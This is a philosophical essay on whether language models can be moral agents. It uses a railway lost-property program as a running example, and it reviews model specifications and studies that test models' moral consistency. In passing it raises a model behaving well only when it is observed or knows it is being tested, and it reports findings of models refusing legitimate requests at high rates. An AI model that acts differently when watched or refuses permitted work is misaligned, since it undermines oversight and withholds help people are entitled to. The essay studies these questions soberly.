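Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, adds that we might have reason to keep some decisions from a machine even if it were a moral agent. If two human doctors are equally competent, it should not matter which of them makes a decision. Semler thinks we should not be as indifferent when the choice is between a human and a moral agent that is not conscious. Only the human feels emotions and, on Semler's assumptions, only the human is owed moral consideration. She thinks these differences matter when a decision involves a relationship or certain kinds of responsibility.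 Sparrow's observations about Adam may be most useful as support for this point. A son's decision about his dying father might need to come from someone who can grieve, even if a being that cannot grieve can act for moral reasons.

### Whether chance amounts to choice

Language models can give different answers to the same question. At each step, a model calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text, and the program usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Someone might hope that this randomness gives the model a little freedom.

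*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models are not moral agents. Keshet says moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does. Its thoughts must mean something *to it*, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because we read it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. A model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being bound by either statement.

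Keshet is clearly right about chance. Suppose the program has a 98% chance of refusing a claimant who asks whether a woman's new address is in her wallet. If the same man said the same words at all thousand counters, about 20 drawers would open. Chance, rather than a moral choice, would separate those 20 copies from the other 980. The railway could also set the program to always give its most probable answer. No drawer would then open, but the program would be no more or less of an agent.

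But if the program responds to reasons, it does so through changes in its chance of refusing, not through the random draw. Suppose it refuses only 0.1% of ordinary claims, and the chance rises to 98% when the man asks about the address. Keshet would say that this change reflects statistical patterns in language and not an appreciation of reasons. That may be true, but a statistical description does not establish it, just as describing a clerk's brain cell by cell would not show that he failed to notice the stalker.

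Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes models that learn to predict the next word of human text and never produce answers of their own during training. Developers now commonly add reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the ones that score well more likely. This weakens the claim that the model's abilities consist only of regularities in what people have written, though it does not show that the answers mean anything to the model.

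Formosa and colleagues are sceptical for a different reason. They think current AI systems lack even the basic agency of a bacterium, which continually adjusts what it does to stay alive, whereas an AI system pursues objectives that somebody else specified. This comparison is a little unfair, because bacteria did not choose to pursue survival, and some AI systems now work on a task for hours and change their approach when something fails. The more relevant objection here is that such systems cannot reflect on their values and revise them.

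Formosa and colleagues think a future machine might count as a limited moral agent, without being conscious, if it could identify and weigh moral considerations across a wide range of new situations. A toaster with a warning light is designed to prevent burns, but it does not turn on the light because it has worked out that it ought to warn people. Even a toaster that had worked this out would be a very narrow moral agent, since it could only make toast and turn on a light. The program at the counter would be somewhere between the toaster and the future machine, depending on how many kinds of trouble it could recognise.

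### One set of weights at a thousand counters

Likeness starts to matter when we ask how the program's decisions affect people. A human clerk who decides that "brownish" is near enough to tan has decided one claim. When the program decides this, the same weights will produce much the same answer at every counter for everyone who describes a wallet that way, so each answer works like a policy. Korsgaard's clerk has to imagine his maxim as a law to find out whether it is a good one, but the program's way of treating one traveller is already close to a law for all of them.

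Mistakes are also distributed differently. Suppose a thief invents a trick, and each of a thousand human clerks independently has a 5% chance of falling for it. Now suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the program has a flaw that would make every copy fall for it.

| | 1,000 independent clerks | One program at 1,000 counters |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of counters fooled | 50 | 50 |
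| Chance that no counter is fooled | almost 0% | 95% |
| Chance that every counter is fooled | almost 0% | 5% |

The average is the same, but about 950 of the clerks would see through the trick, and one of them could warn the rest. If the program has the blind spot, every copy has it, so no copy can warn another. The railway therefore has a safety reason to want some variety among its clerks, but that variety does not make any single clerk more of a moral agent.

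It is also unclear who the individual is. Suppose the copy at counter 7 gives a stalker the address. The copy at counter 8 has done nothing, but only because the stalker joined a different queue. We might blame the copy that gave out the address, but if each copy lasts only one conversation, it will be gone before anybody complains. We might blame the weights, but the same weights ran at the 999 counters where nothing went wrong. Or we might blame the character that all the copies share, which could survive if the railway installed a new version with different weights.

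Winch's argument would also be hard to apply to copies of the same machine. Winch and Captain Vere could perhaps both be right about Billy Budd, because each learned something about himself. If two copies received the same facts and one condemned Billy while the other acquitted him, the difference would come from chance, and neither would have learned anything about itself.

Accountability depends largely on what happens after a complaint. A copy might reconsider within a conversation, for example by refusing a third claimant after a traveller points out that all three have used exactly the same words. But unless later copies have a record of that exchange, they will treat the next traveller as before. Someone at the developer would have to retrain the program, and that person, not the program, would be doing the reconsidering. A program whose copies shared a memory would be a better candidate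 for moral agency, since one traveller's complaint could change decisions at every counter by the evening.

Until then, it may be most promising to hold the railway, developer and program accountable as a group. Together they resemble one of Courtenage's companies, and they include people who can answer the traveller's letter.

### What two developers want from their models

Developers of language models have to decide how far copies of a model should follow fixed rules and how far they should use judgement. Two developers have published long documents about this, which describe how they want their models to behave rather than how the models do behave.

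Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. The company generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing rules. It grants that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to manipulate, but thinks they often fail in unanticipated situations. It also worries that a narrow rule can teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. The contrast between rules and judgement is close to Ryle's distinction between drill and training.

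Anthropic keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons capable of mass casualties. It wants Claude to keep to these even when it cannot immediately answer an argument against them. People who know that clever arguments can mislead them have a reason to hold firm, so doing so need not be a failure to respond to reasons. Korsgaard's lawyer would have done better to produce the second will without reasoning about it. The case for firmness is stronger when there are many copies of Claude, because an argument that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

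In the constitution, Anthropic also points out that the choices of copies with the same weights are highly correlated, so consistent mistakes compound. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are harmless enough to grant even if most senders mean badly. A lost-property program could treat the question about the address the same way, since few honest claimants need to ask it and a wrong answer could get someone killed.

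Anthropic wants Claude to be free to reach unusual ethical conclusions in discussion but to keep a strong default of "acting in conventional, expected ways", a combination Mill might have found odd. Claude may refuse to take part in something it judges wrong, even if Anthropic asks for it, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it. A new clerk who knew that her judgement was untested might reasonably adopt the same policy for her first year, and she could explain why she was conforming.

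OpenAI's December 2025 Model Spec relies more on an order of authority. OpenAI sets some rules that nobody can override. Instructions from developers who build products on the model rank next, followed by users' instructions and then defaults that the model can adjust to the context. If two of the highest rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. It still needs judgement, because OpenAI wants it to follow the spirit of its instructions as well as the letter. But it should not adopt goals beyond those its instructions imply, and OpenAI specifically rules out enforcing morality, for example by whistleblowing.

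This is closer to Weber's ideal official than to MacIntyre's moral agent, and it carries the same risk if the people giving the instructions are accountable to nobody. OpenAI's fixed rules are meant to prevent the worst cases. Anthropic's approach gives the model more room to refuse on grounds that no rule covers, so it depends more on whether the model's judgement is good.

Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to endorse the constitution as its own, and remarks that "everyone's character comes from somewhere". It also concedes that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, so the endorsement is not strong evidence that the document is right. The endorsement would also be weak evidence that the values are Claude's own, since Fromm's second visitor gave sincere reasons for a forecast he had got from the radio. The railway would learn little about whether its program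 had any judgement of its own by asking it whether it agreed with the procedure. It would learn more by changing the facts of the claims and seeing which drawers opened.

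## What tests of language models show about uniform moral behaviour

To find out whether its lost-property program had any judgement, the railway would have to run two kinds of test. In one, it would change only details that should make no difference, such as the wording of a claim, and see whether the decision stayed the same. In the other, it would change a morally relevant fact, for instance by having the claimant ask for the owner's new address, and see whether the decision changed.

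Suppose the railway tries a language model on 100 claims. When the railway rewords the claims, the model reverses 5 decisions, though it should reverse none. When the railway alters the fact that should decide each claim, the model reverses only 10, though it should reverse all 100. With so few claims, the difference between 5 and 10 could easily be due to chance. The model is uniform but unresponsive, like the clerk who never refused a dangerous claimant, although someone who saw only the first result might call it principled.

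The second test would be just as misleading alone. A model that decided by coin toss would change about half its decisions when the facts changed, so it would look more responsive than the first model, but it would also change about half when only the wording changed.

Researchers also have to ask the same question several times, because chance affects a model's answers. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, separates *consistency* (the same answer to the same question) from *robustness* (the same answer after an irrelevant change) and *coherence* (answers to relevantly different questions that make sense together). He wonders about a model whose answers vary from one attempt to the next but settle on a clear result over enough repetitions. The model may be unreliable, or the settled result may be its real view.

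### Rewording the question

In early tests, trivial changes to a prompt could alter a model's moral answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about these models' moral judgements were untenable.

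Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tested whether a model can stick to one ethical position. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia wakes every morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, they wrote three questions that invited the model to think about duties, three about outcomes and three about character, 36 in all. They put the questions to three fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They then translated the answers into logical formulas, with help from Google's Gemini and human annotators, and looked for contradictions between answers given from the same ethical position.

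The highest reported contradiction rate is 78%, from 7 of the 9 pairs of answers about the dying woman when the questions concerned duties. Across all 108 pairs, the reported contradictions total 19, or about 18%.

Even the lower figure is hard to interpret, because some of the questions differ in more than wording. One question is whether it is right to lie to the woman, and another is whether it is right to tell her the truth. Someone with a settled view should say yes to one and no to the other. In a scenario about library funding, one question adds that people near the small branches have no alternative, and another adds that the busy branches will be overwhelmed. Anyone who cares about outcomes should consider both facts. The study therefore mixes the two kinds of test, and some of the instability it reports may be responsiveness to relevant differences.

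The logical method is also very strict. One Llama answer made the rightness of the lie depend on motives and consequences, and another made it depend on weighing honesty against harm. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict, but few readers would. A model could score well on this measure by answering "it depends" every time, even though that answer would not help the woman's child.

### Changing the facts

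*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the details of a crime. In each scenario, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The assaults range from a shove in a hallway to a beating that puts the victim in hospital, and the culprit may be anyone from a stranger to a relative of the witness. The researchers asked six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it in that situation?" They worded each scenario several ways, which made 1,296 questions, and ran each question three times.

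On average, the models answered that reporting was right and that they would do it, each more than 90% of the time. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit was close to the witness. For example, when the witness's best friend had broken into a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but that loyalty would keep people from doing it.

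It is consistent to think that people ought to report burglars and that they often don't, but the study treats this gap as an inconsistency that could make the models' advice seem detached from how people live. Unlike the village worthy, these models conformed to a norm even when they predicted that most people would break it, so they were not following the majority.

The high reporting rates are more worrying as a sign that the models respond little to differences between cases. A quarter of the questions concerned minor offences. Even if the models said they would report every more serious crime, an average above 90% means they also said they would report at least 60% of the minor ones. Their answers varied with the seriousness of the crime and the closeness of the culprit, but much less than their predictions about people did.

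Whether they *should* have varied more is a moral question. Someone who sympathises with Levy's son, who would not report his own father, will think closeness matters and will call a model that ignores it unresponsive. Someone who thinks family ties are irrelevant here will call the same model robust. Testers therefore have to decide which facts matter morally before they can design the two tests. They can avoid much of this dispute by choosing facts whose moral relevance hardly anyone would question, such as whether the claimant is stalking the owner.

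Lazar's laboratory has tested whether models can tell when a rule does not deserve obedience. The researchers collected realistic requests for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone without authority, and checked that helping would harm nobody. They added control cases in which a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect. xAI's Grok made the opposite mistake and helped with many of the harmful requests as well as the harmless ones. Gemini and Anthropic's Claude did better, though Lazar says every model was too ready to enforce bad rules.

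The GPT models come close to the hypothetical model that keeps its decision in 90 of 100 altered cases. Lazar blames OpenAI's Model Spec, which he thinks tells models to defer to authority. This is plausible, but comparing finished models cannot show which part of their training made the difference. He gives no refusal rates in his essay, so it is hard to say how large the differences were.

Another of the laboratory's experiments measured coherence. The researchers took 100 statements and wrote seven versions of each, in which the feature that made it worth choosing grew step by step. A ladder of this sort might run from saving one life to saving a thousand. Models then had to choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per comparison. A model that really values saving lives should choose the higher rungs more often than the lower ones. The best models scored between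 70% and 80%, and a model that had not yet been through the training that turns it into an assistant scored 10%. (Lazar defines the score as the share of cases that broke the expected order, but he treats a high score as good, so he presumably means the share that kept to it.)

Models were more coherent about subjects close to those their developers had trained them on. Lazar suspects that a model's trained character may not extend far beyond such subjects, but he has not yet tested this.

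### Telling moral reasoning from its imitation

A model might pass both kinds of test by imitating people who reason well. In 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence in language models. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the roadmap and includes comments from co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. The roadmap distinguishes *moral performance*, or giving morally appropriate answers, from *moral competence*, or giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Kant's shopkeeper showed moral performance but not moral competence, because he treated his customers fairly out of self-interest.

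Imitation is a particular problem with language models because their training data includes most of the moral questions that researchers use, along with commentary on them. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls this the "facsimile problem", following Haas and colleagues. A model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments. May and his co-authors recommend new questions, designed so that a model can't answer them by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

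They also point out that models are brittle, and have given opposite answers to identical questions when asked for a short free answer instead of a multiple-choice one. They want testers to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant features within each question. For example, most people disapprove of lying to one's spouse but accept a lie that keeps a surprise party secret, while the day of the week makes no difference. Moral norms also differ between cultures. They think no clever test can solve this, and suggest an international effort to develop evaluations for particular cultures.

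People's impressions of a language model are a poor substitute for testing it, because people tend to see a mind behind fluent text, much as they see faces in clouds. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call this tendency "linguistic pareidolia" in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

New questions make it harder for a model to repeat an answer it has read, but it might still have learned to imitate how sensible people generally respond. At some point it becomes hard to say what such an imitation lacks. If a model could recognise stalkers whatever words they used, even in cases unlike any described before, it would have the ability that made clerk A better than clerk B. We could still doubt that it cared about the owner. May does not think current models are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

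Lazar is more impressed by current models. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues 2025), he and his co-authors asked people and models to analyse twelve cases. Judges who did not know which analyses were human rated the models' at least as highly, although the models did worse when the researchers added irrelevant details. In a later test with 1,000 cases, models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first without and then with added distractions. Capable models picked out much the same features both times, but a very small model did not. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) also compares a model's answers with one another, because researchers who used a second model as the judge would first have to know that it was morally sensitive.

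These results concern only the first of Semler's three abilities, noticing the facts that matter. A model might list "the claimant used to live with the owner" every time and still open the drawer. Written cases also make these facts easier to notice because, as Lazar says, whoever condensed the situation to a few hundred words has already done most of the noticing. A clerk has to pick out the question about the address from an afternoon of chatter.

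Researchers can also look for moral concepts inside a model, which represents text as long lists of numbers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared the numbers for scenarios about one moral concern, such as care or loyalty, with those for other scenarios. The average difference gave them a "direction" for each concern. In 14 models, these directions separated moral concerns roughly as people do. When the researchers shifted a model's numbers along one of these directions, its moral answers changed predictably.

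This is good evidence that moral concepts help produce the answers rather than just appear in them. It does not show that the model acts for moral reasons, since a con artist also has a working concept of loyalty and uses it to choose his victims.

### Trained characters in new situations

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied whether training a language model on one kind of moral case affects how it handles others. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, which they had first trained to be helpful without regard to safety. They wrote three constitutions based on consequences, duties and virtues, and a fourth describing an assistant that accepts human authority and serves the good of humanity. Another model used each constitution to criticise and revise answers to harmful requests, such as a question about the best time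 of day to rob a shop, and the researchers trained Mistral on the revised answers.

The researchers trained some versions on 500 answers covering many kinds of harm, and others on 500 answers about harassment alone or illegal acts alone. All versions also received 500 examples of ordinary helpfulness. The narrowly trained versions still became significantly safer in general, even on kinds of harm filtered out of their training. They also took on the expected outlook. For example, a version narrowly trained on the consequentialist constitution agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty. But some constitutions generalised better than others, and they ranked differently after broad training than after narrow training.

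In Ryle's terms, this looks more like training than drill, since a model drilled only on harassment should have learned to refuse only harassment. But a test made up only of harmful requests cannot show whether the model recognises harm or now refuses more requests of every kind. The examples of ordinary helpfulness make the second explanation less likely, but ruling it out would require testing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The evidence about outlook is weaker because it comes from asking the model whether it would say a given statement.

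Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, cite research in which models' answers to personality questionnaires failed to predict their behaviour. They prefer to observe how a model behaves in different situations. They built seventeen characters on one model with the same tools and memory, varying only the written description of each character's personality. They look for consistency in stable if-then patterns, an idea they take from the personality psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda, rather than in identical behaviour everywhere. In their view, a warm character should answer a grieving person differently from someone planning a trip.

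A stable if-then pattern is a better standard than sameness, and it fits the honest friend, who returns wallets to their owners but won't give them to stalkers. A very stable pattern can still be bad, like that of the clerk who refused dangerous claims only when his supervisor was watching.

Brennan and Cheong compared a sceptical character with an earnest one by asking both what to do about a coworker who keeps taking credit for the user's work. Both advised a calm, direct conversation and suggested almost the same words for it. The sceptical character, in keeping with its scepticism, added that the user should work out whether the coworker was careless or malicious, and collect evidence before going to a manager. This advice does not show whether the character would respond differently to a malicious coworker. Testing that would require telling it that the coworker was malicious and seeing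 whether the advice changed. Brennan and Cheong present these comparisons as case studies, not controlled experiments.

### How alike different models are

Separately developed models may also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" fall into two groups.

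Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the metaphors do not fall into two groups. They also object that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Two students who answer the same exam question will write more similar essays than two who answer different questions, even if neither copied. With a fairer comparison, much of the similarity disappeared, but some remained. Changing the instructions also reliably made the answers more varied. They do not claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

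*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares people's judgements of real dilemmas with those of language models. The models agreed with people when most people shared a view, but when people were divided, the models tended towards the majority view and relied on a narrower range of values than people did. The gap between models and people shrank considerably when the researchers prompted the models to consider more values.

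If this is right, agreement between several models is weaker evidence than it seems. Five models that all find a request harmless have probably learned from many of the same texts, so they may be like the three clerks who copied one another's opinion. But GPT models and Grok made opposite mistakes about which rules to enforce, so what their developers train them to do seems to matter as well.

### From test results to accountability

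If a model kept its verdicts when only the wording changed and reversed them when the decisive fact changed, even in situations unlike those in its training, that would be good evidence of what Fischer and Ravizza call receptivity to reasons. It would be weaker evidence of reactivity, because most of these tests only ask a model what it thinks or would do. For example, the six models that said they would report a crime only stated an intention and did not report anyone. Researchers could learn more by giving a model a real task, introducing a reason to stop, and observing what it does. Even then, a model that could tell it was being tested might behave like the clerk who refused stalkers only under supervision. Lazar expects this difficulty when his laboratory tests whether models will help people evade the orders of unjust regimes.

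Accountability also depends on what happens after somebody objects, which single questions cannot show. A better test would include a good objection in half of the conversations and a bad one in the other half, and count how often the model gave way to each. Brennan and Cheong propose something similar, in which a user flatters the model or disputes a correct answer, and researchers compare its responses with those it gives without such pressure. A model that gave way only to good objections could take some part in the exchange of demands and justifications that accountability involves. But the result would not show whether the next traveller would benefit from the objection, or whether it was fair to blame the model for a mistake that its developer should have foreseen.

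Keshet and Semler could both accept every test result and still disagree about what a moral agent needs.

Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence, without assuming that it has human-like intentions or moral responsibility. The railway could call its program an agentic tool however well it did in the tests. Good results would be a reason to let the program handle more claims without supervision, but if it gave a traveller's wallet to a thief, the traveller would still need a person at the railway to complain to.
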